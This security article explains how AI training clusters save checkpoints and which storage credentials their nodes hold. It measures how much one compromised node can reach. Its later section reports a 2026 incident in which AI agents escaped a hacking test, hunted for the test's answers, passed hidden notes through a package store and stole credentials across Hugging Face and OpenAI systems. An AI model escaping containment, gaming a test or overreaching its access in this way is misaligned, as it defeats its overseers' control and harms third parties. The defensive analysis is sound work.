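# Storage credentials on AI training nodes and the damage one compromised node can do

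## How a training cluster saves and restores its work, and with whose credentials

A training cluster is a group of servers that work together, often for weeks, to train one machine-learning model. Each server is called a node and typically holds eight GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. The training software runs one process, called a rank, on each GPU and numbers the ranks from zero. A large model does not fit on one GPU, so each rank holds and updates only a piece of it.

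Training jobs on thousands of nodes are interrupted frequently, "potentially hourly", according to Google Cloud's guide *Train large-scale machine learning models on GKE with Multi-Tier Checkpointing*. When one node fails, the others cannot continue without its piece of the model, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the whole training state. That state consists of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the optimizer state (running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight and needs to resume where it stopped). Each rank saves its own piece of the checkpoint, called a shard. After a failure, the ranks load the latest checkpoint and repeat only the work done since.

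Checkpoints are usually stored in an object store, a storage service that programs reach over HTTP, such as Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. An object store keeps named objects in large containers called buckets. It has no true folders, but objects whose names share a prefix, such as "run-7/step-40000/", behave much like files in the same folder, and administrators often grant permission prefix by prefix. A node needs a credential to read or write objects, and the same credential usually covers every checkpoint of the run, so whoever takes over one node can read them all.

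### A hypothetical run

A hypothetical run trains a model with one trillion parameters (also called weights) on 2,048 nodes. Real runs have used nearly as many nodes. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 16,000 GPUs in 2,000 nodes, according to Lockwood's *LLM training without a parallel file system*.

The checkpoint holds 12 bytes for each parameter: 4 for the weight and 4 for each of the two running averages that Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps. Someone who only wants to run the model needs just the weights and can store each one in 2 bytes.

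| Quantity | Working | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 2,048 nodes × 8 GPUs | 16,384 |
| One checkpoint | 10¹² parameters × 12 bytes | 12 TB |
| Weights alone | 10¹² parameters × 2 bytes | 2 TB |
| One node's share of a checkpoint | 12 TB ÷ 2,048 | about 5.9 GB |
| One rank's share | 12 TB ÷ 16,384 | about 0.73 GB |
| 100 stored checkpoints | 100 × 12 TB | 1.2 PB |
| Link from each node to storage | 100 Gbit/s ÷ 8 bits per byte | 12.5 GB/s |
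| Time for a node to move its share | 5.9 GB ÷ 12.5 GB/s | about 0.5 s |

The half second is a lower bound because the nodes' links could together carry 2,048 × 12.5 GB/s, or 25.6 TB/s, far more than a store is likely to accept. Lockwood cites a little over 1 TB/s for writes to Microsoft's disk-based Azure Blob storage, and at 1 TB/s a 12 TB checkpoint takes 12 seconds to write.

The 5.9 GB is also a lower bound, at least for a restart. Large runs usually train several identical copies of the model on different data. Saving one copy is enough, but a restart has to load the state into every copy. If the hypothetical run held 16 copies, each spread over 128 nodes, every node would have to load 12 TB ÷ 128, or about 94 GB.

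Google Cloud recommends waiting at least 30 minutes between checkpoint uploads to its object store. A run that uploads every 30 minutes collects a hundred checkpoints in about two days, and Google Cloud leaves it to the customer to delete old ones. Red Hat's *Configuring model checkpointing for distributed training with Kubeflow Trainer V2* also warns that uploaded checkpoints stay in the bucket until somebody removes them.

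### One save

Two checkpoint libraries show how a training cluster saves its work. One is built into PyTorch, a widely used training framework, and the other is Orbax, which Google wrote for the JAX framework.

Each rank first copies its shard from GPU memory into the node's ordinary memory. Training must pause during the copy so that the weights don't change partway through, then resumes while a background thread uploads the data. *Orbax* (Gaffney, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for both steps for Llama 3.1 405B on 64 GPUs, writing to Google Cloud Storage. The median pause was 12.8 seconds with Orbax and 7.9 seconds with PyTorch. The upload took 173 seconds with Orbax and 595 seconds with PyTorch.

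To coordinate the upload in PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022), every rank plans what it will write, a coordinator rank combines the plans, and then all the ranks write at once. Each rank writes at least one file of its own, so a single checkpoint of the hypothetical run contains at least 16,384 objects. Orbax gives each node its own subdirectory so that no node has to wait for another while writing.

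After the last rank finishes, the coordinator writes an index that maps each piece of the model to the file that holds it. In Orbax, the coordinator first reads small metadata files from the other nodes' subdirectories, so even a save involves some reading.

A save ends with a commit marker, a small object that shows the checkpoint is complete. According to Orbax's *Atomicity*, the marker is named "commit_success" and is used only on storage that cannot rename a directory in a single step. In PyTorch, the coordinator marks a save as successful by writing the index last. If a node dies during a save, the marker never appears, and the job restarts from the previous checkpoint.

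### One restart

If node 700 fails, the job stops. The scheduler, the program that assigns machines to jobs, replaces the node with a spare and restarts all 16,384 ranks. The restart clears GPU memory across the cluster, so every rank must reload its state, including the ranks on the 2,047 healthy nodes.

To restore their work, the ranks look for the latest complete checkpoint. In PyTorch, every rank reads the checkpoint's index and then fetches only the data for its own shards from the store. Orbax works in much the same way, except that one leader lists the available checkpoints and shares the list, because thousands of processes listing a long history at once can overload the storage. With the 405-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, Gaffney and colleagues measured a median load time of 117 seconds for Orbax and 170 for PyTorch. Many large runs first try faster copies, in a node's own memory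 or on a neighbouring node, and use the object store only when those are gone.

### Where a node gets its credential

Every request to the store is made under an identity, the account or role to which the storage system attributes it. The store then checks that identity's scope, meaning which actions it may perform and on which objects. Scope is set separately from identity, so an administrator can change what an identity may do without changing the machines that use it. A token can also carry less than the identity's full scope. According to Google Cloud, its machines receive a token with all the scopes of their account by default, but an application can request a more limited one.

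Many cloud credentials are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use exactly as any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. The store checks whether the token is valid and what it permits, but not who sent it.

There are three common ways for a node to come by a credential.

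The oldest kind of credential is a static key, a pair of strings that an administrator creates once and that works until someone replaces it. In Red Hat's instructions, the administrator types an S3 access key and secret key into a dashboard. The software stores them as a secret in Kubernetes, which runs containers across a cluster in units called pods. A training job often has one pod per node, and each pod holds the same keys in plain text, as environment variables, from the moment it starts.

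A machine role removes the need for a stored key. The administrator attaches a role to the virtual machine, and any program on it can then request temporary credentials from the metadata service, a local address that only the machine can reach. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, the reply contains an access key, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time. AWS rotates these credentials automatically and supplies new ones at least five minutes before the old ones expire. Google's metadata service returns a single bearer token that lasts about an hour. The role applies to the whole machine, and AWS's *Use instance metadata to manage your EC2 instance* warns that authentication does not protect the metadata and that any software running on the machine can potentially view it.

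A client using AWS's temporary credentials signs each request with the secret key and never sends the key itself, so the credentials are not strictly bearer tokens. For storage access the difference hardly matters, because the metadata service returns the secret key along with the access key ID and session token, and anyone with a copy of all three can sign requests too.

A workload identity gives permission to the pod instead of the machine. On Google's Kubernetes service, GKE, the program still requests a token from the metadata address, but a server on the node intercepts the request. According to Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE*, this server gets a signed token from Kubernetes that names the pod's service account (the account under which Kubernetes runs the pod). It then exchanges that token at a Google service for an access token, which lasts one hour by default.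 On Amazon's Kubernetes service, EKS, an agent on each node fetches temporary credentials for the role associated with the pod's service account, according to AWS's *Understand how EKS Pod Identity works*.

Workload identity can separate a training pod from a monitoring pod on the same node, but by itself it doesn't separate the pods of one training job from each other. Google treats all pods that use the same service account as one identity, even across clusters in the same project if the names match. In the hypothetical run, all 2,048 nodes would therefore appear to the store as a single caller.

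### Why thousands of nodes hold the same permission

One reason to give nodes broad storage permissions is that nodes are interchangeable. The spare that replaces node 700 has to do whatever node 700 did, and the scheduler may give it any position in the run. A permission limited to node 700's files would have to move with the work at every failure, and failures may happen hourly.

The same nodes save and load checkpoints. Each rank fetches its own data at a restart, so the simplest arrangement is to let the credential that writes a checkpoint also read it.

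No one can know in advance which files a given rank will need, because the layout can change between starts. An engineer may resume on fewer GPUs or split the model differently. Engineers call this resharding, and Gaffney and colleagues give an example. Sixty-four devices save a table of numbers as a grid of 16 by 4 pieces, so each device writes a sixteenth of the rows and a quarter of the columns. The run then restarts on 64 devices that each hold a sixty-fourth of the rows and all the columns. Every device now needs data from four of the old pieces, three of which other devices may have written, and uses only a quarter of the rows in each. A rule that let each rank read only what it had written would break this restart.

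There are good reasons to give every node access to the whole of the latest checkpoint, but vendors' guides grant much broader permissions. Google Cloud's checkpointing add-on uses one service account on every accelerator node, and Google Cloud has the customer grant that account the "Storage Object User" role on the entire bucket. The role allows overwriting and deleting objects, although the add-on itself never changes or deletes a backup. SkyPilot is a tool that launches AI jobs on cloud machines, and a sample policy in its manual, under *Using IAM Roles for S3 Access on EKS*, allows reading, writing, deleting and listing across a whole bucket. On HyperPod, Amazon's managed service for training clusters, all nodes inherit the permissions of one cluster role, according to AWS Labs. AWS's ready-made policy for such a role allows a node to list and read buckets whose names begin with "sagemaker-",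 whichever job the data in them came from.

A bucket-wide grant is easy to set up, and it keeps working when the number of nodes or the layout of the model changes. But it also covers more data as the run continues. Restarting the hypothetical run requires one 12 TB checkpoint, while the grant covers all 1.2 PB in the bucket.

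## How to measure what one node can reach

A node's blast radius is everything an attacker could read, change, delete or copy out after taking over the node. An administrator can work it out before any attack by listing the credentials on the node and looking up what each one allows.

The list should assume that the attacker has become root, the Linux administrator account, which can read every file on the machine and every process's memory. Many intruders start with less, such as control of one program inside a container, but training containers are often weak barriers. For example, SkyPilot's *Advanced Configuration* lists options that SkyPilot always applies to jobs in Docker containers. These options put the container on the machine's own network, give it powerful administrative rights and turn off AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what programs may do.

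### Listing the credentials

The credential that matters may belong to another program on the node rather than to the training job. With Google's checkpointing add-on, the training program only writes to a volume in the node's memory, and a separate agent on the same node uploads the files. Someone who checked only the training pod might find no access to the bucket, even though the agent can read and delete everything in it.

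The machine usually has its own account too. Workload identity keeps the training pod from using it, but anyone with root on the machine still can. Google Cloud's instructions for the add-on include an optional step that lets the machines' default account read the checkpoint bucket. If a customer takes that step and later narrows what the pods may read, every checkpoint can still be read through the machine's account.

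The node also has a Kubernetes credential, which belongs to the kubelet, the program that starts and supervises the node's pods. According to Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization*, the kubelet can read the secrets of the pods assigned to its node. An attacker who takes its credential can read any static S3 keys stored as secrets for those pods, without breaking into the pods. Unless an administrator enables the NodeRestriction plugin, a kubelet can also modify the records of other nodes and their pods.

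On EKS, each pod that uses Pod Identity has a token stored in a file, and the agent on the node exchanges this token for the pod's temporary credentials. The token lasts 24 hours in the example in AWS's *Amazon EKS Pod Identity*. The agent gets permission to make the exchange through the node's role, according to AWS's *Set up the Amazon EKS Pod Identity Agent*, so root can copy the token files and make the same exchange. AWS says the agent gives credentials only to pods on its own node, so compromising one node does not expose the roles of every pod in the cluster. But pods come and go during a run that lasts weeks, so the list should cover every workload the scheduler might place on the node, including monitoring and logging agents, not just those running there today.

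Some nodes hold an engineer's personal credentials. On Google Cloud and Azure, SkyPilot by default copies the user's own credential files to the machines it creates, so that jobs can read private buckets and launch more machines. The NO_UPLOAD setting stops this. The SERVICE_ACCOUNT setting stops it only partly. When a user chooses it for AWS, machines in other clouds still receive the user's AWS credentials.

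### Looking up what each credential allows

Permissions belong to identities, so the administrator must first find the identity behind each credential. Datadog Security Labs shows how to do this on EKS with two commands. One lists the associations between service accounts and roles, and the other returns the role for a given association. The administrator then reads every policy attached to that role, along with the policies on the buckets and the encryption keys. The key policies matter because S3 returns the contents of an object encrypted with a customer's key only to callers who may also decrypt with that key. Encryption therefore narrows the blast radius only if some of the identities that can read the objects cannot decrypt them.

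The names of roles and policies are a poor guide to what a node can reach. According to Google Cloud's *IAM roles for Cloud Storage*, the Storage Legacy Bucket Reader role can list a bucket's objects but cannot read their contents, and at least one published "write-only" policy for checkpoints also allows reading. A node can also have access that nobody granted on purpose, because a new Google bucket by default gives read and write access to everyone who holds the broad Editor role on the project.

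Similar permissions also work differently from one cloud to another. On S3, permission to write an object includes permission to replace an existing object of the same name. On Google Cloud, a role can grant permission to create new objects without granting permission to overwrite existing ones.

The administrator should record separately what each credential can read, overwrite, delete and pass on, because these permissions lead to different kinds of damage. Read access lets an attacker steal the model. Overwrite access lets an attacker plant a checkpoint that all 2,048 nodes of the hypothetical run will load at the next restart. Delete access can destroy the whole run, because an attacker can erase the checkpoints and then crash the node to stop the job. The work could then be recovered only from copies in the other nodes' memory.

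Passing on access or data is the hardest to see. It includes issuing further credentials, copying data to an outside account and taking on another identity. For example, anyone with an S3 credential can sign a link that lets other people download an object until the credential expires.

Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* (2025) describes a much longer chain. The default role in SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, could read and write every bucket in the customer's account. Aqua's researchers put a program inside a model and showed that SageMaker runs it automatically when a user loads the model. The program searched the account for buckets belonging to Glue, Amazon's data-processing service, and added a backdoor to the scripts stored there without using any Glue permissions. The backdoor was built to steal the credentials of the next Glue job that ran those scripts. Glue's own default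 role had full access to S3, so an attacker could then alter the templates that administrators use to set up cloud resources and gain administrative rights.

A node can also gain access through stored credentials. SentinelOne's *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI* (2025) describes a test of a SageMaker notebook with the default role. The role could list the names of all the secrets in the account, and it could read any secret whose name began with "AmazonSageMaker-" or that carried a SageMaker tag, whichever team owned it. SentinelOne retrieved another team's API key and a set of database credentials, but AWS denied access to a secret that met neither condition.

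The administrator therefore adds to the list each new identity that a credential can lead to, looks up its permissions, and repeats this until no new identities appear.

### What a compromised node always has

Each node must hold its share of the model in GPU memory and the training data it is processing in ordinary memory, and anyone with root access can read both. Storage permissions cannot prevent this, but they can limit access to anything else.

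In the hypothetical run, the floor is 5.9 GB of model state per node if the run trains a single copy of the model. If it trains 16 copies, each spread over 128 nodes, every node holds about 94 GB. A third of that is weights, 1/128 of the model's total. To run the model, a thief would need the other 127 pieces from the same point in training. If the run goes through its training data once, each node sees about 0.05% of it.

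Some designs increase the minimum amount of data one node can reach. Google's checkpointing add-on copies each node's shard to other nodes. Google Cloud's sample configuration copies it to two, so a node in a similar setup would hold about three shares instead of one.

The training method can extend a node's reach much further. In fully sharded data parallel training, which is widely used, each GPU stores a slice of every layer and gathers the rest from other GPUs just before computing with that layer. In a run that used only this method, every weight would pass through every node at each training step. An attacker with root on one node could collect them all by tampering with the training program, and no limit on storage access would prevent this. Anyone measuring the blast radius therefore needs to know how the engineers have split the model.

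### Comparing what a node may read with what it needs

A node in the hypothetical run needs 5.9 GB of one checkpoint, but its credential can read all 1.2 PB in the bucket. That is 204,800 times as much, because the bucket holds 100 checkpoints and each is split across 2,048 nodes. If the run trains 16 copies of the model and each node must load 94 GB, the ratio falls to 12,800.

The ratio rises as the run continues. A run that saves a checkpoint every half hour and keeps them all adds 48 a day. After 30 days it would have 1,440 checkpoints, and the credential would cover almost three million times what the node needs.

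This ratio helps find excessive permissions, but it does not measure harm well. A thief needs only one complete set of weights, preferably the latest. Deleting 99 of the 100 checkpoints would cut the ratio a hundredfold without making the newest weights harder to steal. It would also leave the owner with fewer backups if an attacker damaged the latest one. The administrator should also record whether the credential can read one complete set of weights.

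### How long a theft takes

The time it takes to copy data out of a node depends on the speed of the connection:

| Data copied | At 100 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone, 2 TB | 160 seconds | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| One checkpoint, 12 TB | 16 minutes | 2.7 hours | 27 hours |
| All 100 checkpoints, 1.2 PB | 27 hours | 11 days | 111 days |

At its full speed of 100 Gbit/s, the node could send out the weights in under three minutes. A real theft would take longer, because the checkpoint stores each weight in 4 bytes and the thief wants only 2. The node would have to read 4 TB from the store, which takes 320 seconds, but it could convert and send the weights as they arrived. Either way, an alarm that takes a person ten minutes to handle would come too late.

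The slower columns apply if the cluster's connection to the outside is slower than its connection to storage, or if the owner limits traffic leaving the cluster. But if the storage service accepts the stolen credential from elsewhere, the thief may need the node for only a few seconds. The thief can then download from many machines at once, and the speed of one node's link no longer limits the theft.

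To copy data inside the storage service, the thief sends a request that names an object and a destination, and the service moves the data without passing it through the node. A checkpoint in the hypothetical run has at least 16,384 objects of up to about 0.73 GB each, so the thief has to send at least 16,384 short requests. The node's link carries almost none of the checkpoint's 12 TB, so monitoring the node's traffic would reveal very little.

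Whether a thief can copy checkpoints straight to their own account depends on the cloud provider. On AWS, when a bucket belongs to another account, both the caller's policy and the bucket's policy must allow the write. A role that can write only to the company's checkpoint bucket therefore cannot copy into a thief's bucket, although the thief can still download the data and upload it with other credentials. On Google Cloud, the bucket's policy is normally enough. A thief can create a bucket, allow the stolen identity to write to it, and copy the checkpoints there, unless the company has set a boundary that forbids it.

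### How the number of nodes changes the risk

If every node has the same credential, an attacker needs to take over only one of them. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker takes over a particular node during the run, and *N* the number of nodes. If the nodes are independent of each other, the chance that the attacker gets at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With a chance of 1 in 10,000 per node, the result is:

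| Number of nodes | Chance of at least one compromised node |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 128 | 1.3% |
| 2,048 | 18.5% |
| 16,384 | 81% |

The 1 in 10,000 is an illustrative assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With 2,048 nodes, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 2% if the chance per node is 1 in 100,000, and 87% if it is 1 in 1,000. For any small *p*, the chance of at least one compromise grows almost in proportion to the number of nodes until it becomes large. Narrowing the credential limits what an attacker gets from a compromised node, but it does not change these percentages.

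The formula assumes that break-ins on different nodes are independent, but they aren't when nodes share software. A cluster's nodes normally start from the same system image and run the same container image, so one poisoned image compromises all of them. If poisoned images accounted for the whole 1-in-10,000 risk per node, the chance of at least one compromised node would be 1 in 10,000 instead of 18.5%, but the attacker would have all 2,048 nodes.

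Limits on individual nodes help little in that case, because the 2,048 nodes together hold the complete model. Limits on the credential would still protect old checkpoints and other teams' data.

If a node's credential allows uploads to the repository that holds the training image, an attacker who takes over that node can also poison the image and compromise other nodes when they restart with it. SentinelOne found that SageMaker's default notebook role could upload container images to any repository with "sagemaker" in its name. Permission to write images therefore belongs in the inventory, even though it doesn't involve access to checkpoints.

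### What vendors' defaults and guides grant

Teams often start with the permissions a vendor's guide suggests. Aqua Security found that many projects create broad roles to avoid breaking something or to spare users from choosing specific buckets.

The agent in Google Cloud's checkpointing add-on, for example, has permission to overwrite and delete backups but never does either. Google has a narrower role, Storage Object Creator, that doesn't allow reading or deleting objects. A customer cannot simply switch to it, because the add-on needs to read objects when it restores a backup and, according to Google Cloud's troubleshooting advice, fails to start without permission to list the bucket's objects.

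SkyPilot's sample policy for S3 also allows deletion, but only in a single bucket. HyperPod's ready-made node policy doesn't allow writing or deleting in S3, but it covers every bucket whose name begins with "sagemaker-". AWS intends this access for fetching the setup scripts that nodes run when they start. The SageMaker software library also creates a default bucket for each customer, and AWS's *Source code for sagemaker.core.helper.session_helper* gives its name as "sagemaker-" followed by the region and account number. Every HyperPod node with this policy can therefore read anything that other teams leave in the default bucket.

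HyperPod clusters that run on EKS need an additional policy, and the one AWS provides lets each node download any container image in the account. Images can contain secrets, such as the database username and password that SentinelOne found in one. The policy also lets a node detach network interfaces without limiting which ones, so an attacker might be able to cut other machines off the network. AWS allows a different role for each group of machines in a cluster, so administrators can use separate roles to keep a broad permission off the training nodes.

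After Aqua reported its findings, AWS changed several defaults and narrowed the permissions of the role that SageMaker creates during setup. According to SentinelOne, the change applies only to new roles, so roles that customers created earlier keep access to every bucket until someone edits them. Aqua also found that the source code of Ray, an open-source system for running machine-learning work across many machines, created a role with full access to S3. Ray's developers had not replied when Aqua published.

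Broad permissions returned on June 4, 2026, when AWS introduced a ready-made policy for SageMaker jobs, including training jobs, that lets them read, write and list every bucket in the customer's account. It also lets them decrypt S3 objects with any of the account's own encryption keys whose policies permit it, so encrypting the checkpoints with a separate key would not necessarily keep such a job out. Unlike the old default role, the policy covers only buckets in the same account, which blocks a direct copy to an outsider's bucket. But it also lets a job run any of the account's Lambda functions, which are small programs with their own permissions.

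These are the storage permissions in each case:

| Default or sample | Can read | Can overwrite | Can delete | Can copy directly to an outside account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's checkpointing agent | One whole bucket | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the outside bucket allows it |
| SkyPilot's sample S3 policy | One whole bucket | Yes | Yes | No |
| HyperPod's node policy | All buckets named "sagemaker-…" | No | No | No |
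| SageMaker's default role before the change | Every bucket in the account | Yes | In at least some buckets | Yes, if the outside bucket allows it |
| SageMaker's job policy of June 2026 | Every bucket in the account | Yes | No | No |
| Ray's default role, as Aqua found it | Every bucket in the account | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the outside bucket allows it |

AWS publishes narrower examples, including one that gives a SageMaker role access only to objects in two named buckets. But an engineer whose training job fails with an "access denied" error is more likely to read AWS re:Post's *How do I resolve Amazon S3 AccessDenied errors in SageMaker AI*. That page lists reading, writing and listing as the permissions a training job needs, and does not suggest limiting them to a particular path.

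An inventory also goes out of date. AWS adds permissions to some of its ready-made policies when it launches new features, so a role can gain access without anyone in the company changing it. Administrators who rely on such policies need to repeat the inventory regularly and whenever they install a new agent on the nodes.

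## What stolen credentials from worker machines have opened

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped the test environment and went looking for the test's answers, which they expected to find at Hugging Face. Both companies later published detailed accounts, which show what many of the stolen credentials allowed.

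The agents took over data-processing workers, which open the datasets that users upload. These workers were not training nodes, but they ran in Kubernetes pods on cloud machines, as many training jobs do, and held the same kinds of credentials: static keys in environment variables, a service account token in each pod, and a machine role available through the metadata service.

### How far the agents got

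The agents got in by uploading datasets that made the workers reveal their own files and later run the agents' code. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran code on 41 production workers, gained root access on at least one node and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code in one pod to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

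Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives the victim's timeline of the intrusion. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints that report's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to the test.

Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) divides the attack into twelve steps. It classes ten as reads and the other two as new tokens that the agents made using something they had already read. Delinea sells identity-security software, so it has an interest in this account, but *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, from the security blog trackr.live, analyzes the same timeline and reaches much the same conclusion. After the initial break-in, nearly every step used a credential that Hugging Face's systems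 were built to accept or a permission that someone had already granted.

These are the main credentials, with what each one allowed:

| Stolen credential | What it allowed | What the agents did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Database password in a worker's environment variables | Access to the dataset service's internal database | Read records; Hugging Face found no changes |
| Node's temporary credentials from the metadata service | Acting as that node in Kubernetes | Requested tokens for other pods' service accounts, valid for 24 hours |
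| Storage driver's service account token | Creating pods anywhere in the cluster | Became root on a node and spread to eleven nodes |
| One Kubernetes secret object | Reading 136 keys at once | Took the keys they needed for the later steps |
| VPN key | Adding machines to the company's private network | Enrolled machines 181 times |
| Connector credential | Administrator rights on every cluster that accepted it | Entered two clusters within one second, and most of the others |
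| Token-signing key | Creating valid identity tokens | Made tokens and used them to read private datasets |
| Code repository credential | Reading and changing some internal repositories | Opened a pull request, which nobody merged |

The storage driver makes storage volumes available to pods. The connector is part of a tool Hugging Face uses to manage access to its Kubernetes clusters.

Most of the damage followed from the secret object with 136 keys. Delinea quotes Hugging Face's assessment that everything afterwards "descends from it". Many of the keys were unrelated to dataset processing, but a single permission covered them all. A bucket-wide grant on checkpoints has the same weakness.

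Encrypting the secrets on disk would not have helped, because Kubernetes decrypts a secret for any caller with permission to read it, as trackr.live points out. Encryption protects against someone who steals the disk, which the agents did not need to do.

### One narrow credential and one shared credential

OpenAI describes a run in which an agent obtained the temporary credentials of a Hugging Face worker's node and held them outside Hugging Face's control. Kubernetes accepted the credentials and let the agent read the records of that node and its pod, but refused its attempts to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's secrets.

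In another run, an agent used a worker's service account token to read the secret that held the connector credential. It used that credential to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations and gain administrator-level access. According to Delinea, Hugging Face had given the connector one credential for all its clusters and had placed that credential in "system:masters", the Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights.

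The two runs began on the same kind of machine, but their outcomes differed because of the permissions. Kubernetes tied the node's credential to one node, so a thief had to break into each further node separately. The connector credential worked on many clusters, so it did not matter which one the agents entered first. The checkpoint credential in the hypothetical run has the same defect because all 2,048 nodes share it.

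Limiting a node's own credential does not contain a break-in if the node also runs a pod with broad permissions. In Hugging Face's timeline, as Delinea and trackr.live summarise it, the agents used a node's identity to obtain tokens for the storage driver's service account. That account could create pods across the cluster, and nothing stopped the agents from creating one with full access to its host machine. Storage drivers usually run a pod on every node, so every node in a training cluster would have this weakness.

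The agents also moved quickly. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, they became root on a node at 19:53 UTC on 11 July and used the connector credential at 22:43, less than three hours later. A token valid for 24 hours therefore gave them far more time than they needed.

### Where the two companies' accounts differ

The companies disagree about how many clusters the agents controlled. OpenAI reports that they had a privileged pod in one cluster and administrator-equivalent access to another, connected cluster, though in one place it describes the latter as read-only access to an inventory. In the same report, it also describes administrative and host-level access across "multiple" clusters. According to Delinea, Hugging Face says the agents gained full administrator rights on two clusters within one second, then access to most of the other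 clusters that accepted the same credential.

Hugging Face's account of the credential's reach is probably more reliable than OpenAI's, because Hugging Face ran the clusters, could see which ones accepted the credential, and had little reason to exaggerate its own mistake. OpenAI's narrower account may include only what the company could confirm from its agents' activity.

The accounts also seem to differ on how the agents obtained the connector credential. In OpenAI's account, a worker's service account token could read it. In Hugging Face's, the agents first became root on a node, used forgery to get stronger tokens, and then found the credential among the 136 keys. These may be descriptions of the same event, or two agents may have taken different routes. The difference matters to anyone copying Hugging Face's repairs, because blocking the metadata service would interrupt the longer route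 but would not stop an attacker from using an ordinary worker token that already had permission to read the secret.

The accounts also differ on a smaller point, how the stolen signing key was used. Delinea reports that Hugging Face saw the forged tokens used only to read the agents' own private datasets. OpenAI says an agent used a forged token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. Hugging Face rotated the key, the only remedy once someone has copied it, because tokens forged with it look exactly like real ones.

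### Why the damage stayed small

Permissions prevented some of the damage. AuthMind, another identity-security company, reports that the policy on the stolen cloud role blocked every request to change anything in Hugging Face's cloud account, and that the agents were refused 84 times when they tried to use the credential store. According to trackr.live, a separate rule stopped the agents from tampering with the scripts that build Hugging Face's software.

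The agents' restraint also prevented some of the damage. Delinea notes that they sent their destructive cloud requests as dry runs, which check whether an action would be allowed without performing it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An attacker who was trying to could have done much more harm with administrator rights on several clusters, for example by deleting workloads or planting altered software. So the refusals are better evidence about permissions than the final damage is.

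### What Hugging Face changed

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that it had closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised nodes, revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and tightened its rules on which pods may run. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution. By the time it published its timeline of the incident, it had blocked all pods from accessing the metadata service.

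Blocking the metadata service is easy and useful, but administrators of a training cluster would first need to check which agents on the node depend on it. trackr.live warns that some of Amazon's storage drivers read from it, and that pods sharing the machine's own network can still reach it after the usual restriction.

The shared connector needed a different repair, a separate credential for each cluster. If Hugging Face had issued these, one theft would have exposed only one cluster. Separate credentials also make an investigation easier, because the logs show which cluster's credential the attacker used.

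Tailscale (2026), which makes the VPN, says the VPN key was reusable and gave each machine enrolled with it the full network access of a machine that runs automated tests. The agents copied the key to computers outside Hugging Face and used it there for several days. Tailscale argues that no stored key was necessary, because a test machine can prove its identity with a short-lived token from its cloud provider. Tailscale sells this feature, but the argument also holds for storage credentials.

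### The credential that OpenAI's research workloads shared

The incident also began with a credential that many of OpenAI's research workloads shared. The credential gave access to an internal package store running Artifactory, from which OpenAI's test environments installed software because they had no direct internet access.

In May, agents used the shared credential to leave notes for one another in the store. They didn't need to exploit a flaw because they had permission to write files, though nobody had expected them to use it for messages. On 26 June, agents in a hacking test combined the same credential with a flaw in Artifactory and obtained administrator rights over the store. After the store stopped working, OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, rebuilt it, and removed the shared credential from new research workloads.

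Removing the credential closed one route, but on 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different flaw in the rebuilt store. Limiting a credential does not protect a service that every workload can reach if the service has other flaws. Training clusters usually have such services too, including package stores, image registries and job schedulers.

The agents later got deep into OpenAI's own systems, although OpenAI says this was separate from the chain that led to Hugging Face. On 13 July they stole the key that the package store used to sign its tokens. Six days later, agents running on a different model found the stolen material in a part of the store that anyone could read and used it to make a new administrator token, which the store accepted. An attacker with a signing key can return later without keeping anything running on the victim's machines.

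On 19 July, agents took tokens from the files of a compromised worker and used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets in OpenAI's secrets service. The secrets included the package store's master keys and credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but the agents still read the secrets at 14:43, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. OpenAI has since announced tighter network limits and faster ways of halting a test.

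By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the known workloads using the family of models behind the attack and locked down the models' weights. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more checkpoint, which was little used. It moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original locations and began re-encrypting the checkpoints with new keys so that the old keys would no longer open them.

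OpenAI did this to contain a model that had attacked other systems, and does not report that the agents read any checkpoint. The six-day gap still shows how hard it can be to account for every copy. Researchers copy checkpoints to test them, resume from them or train variants, and each copy may be stored under different permissions. Limiting the training nodes' credential protects only the copies in the bucket that credential covers.

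### Write access can destroy data

Attackers can do serious harm without copying any data out. In January 2025 the security company Halcyon described ransomware, which it called Codefinger, that targeted data in Amazon S3. The attackers used stolen or leaked AWS keys with permission to read and write objects, and had S3 re-encrypt the victims' data under a key that only the attackers held. AWS does not store such keys, so victims could not recover the data without the attackers' key. The attackers also set the files to be deleted within seven days to pressure victims into paying.

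Some policies, such as AWS's June 2026 policy for SageMaker jobs, allow overwriting files but not deleting them. An attacker can then replace a checkpoint's contents with useless data, which has the same effect as deletion unless the bucket keeps earlier versions. In the hypothetical run, overwriting only the newest few checkpoints would destroy hours of work, and overwriting all 100 would destroy the whole run.

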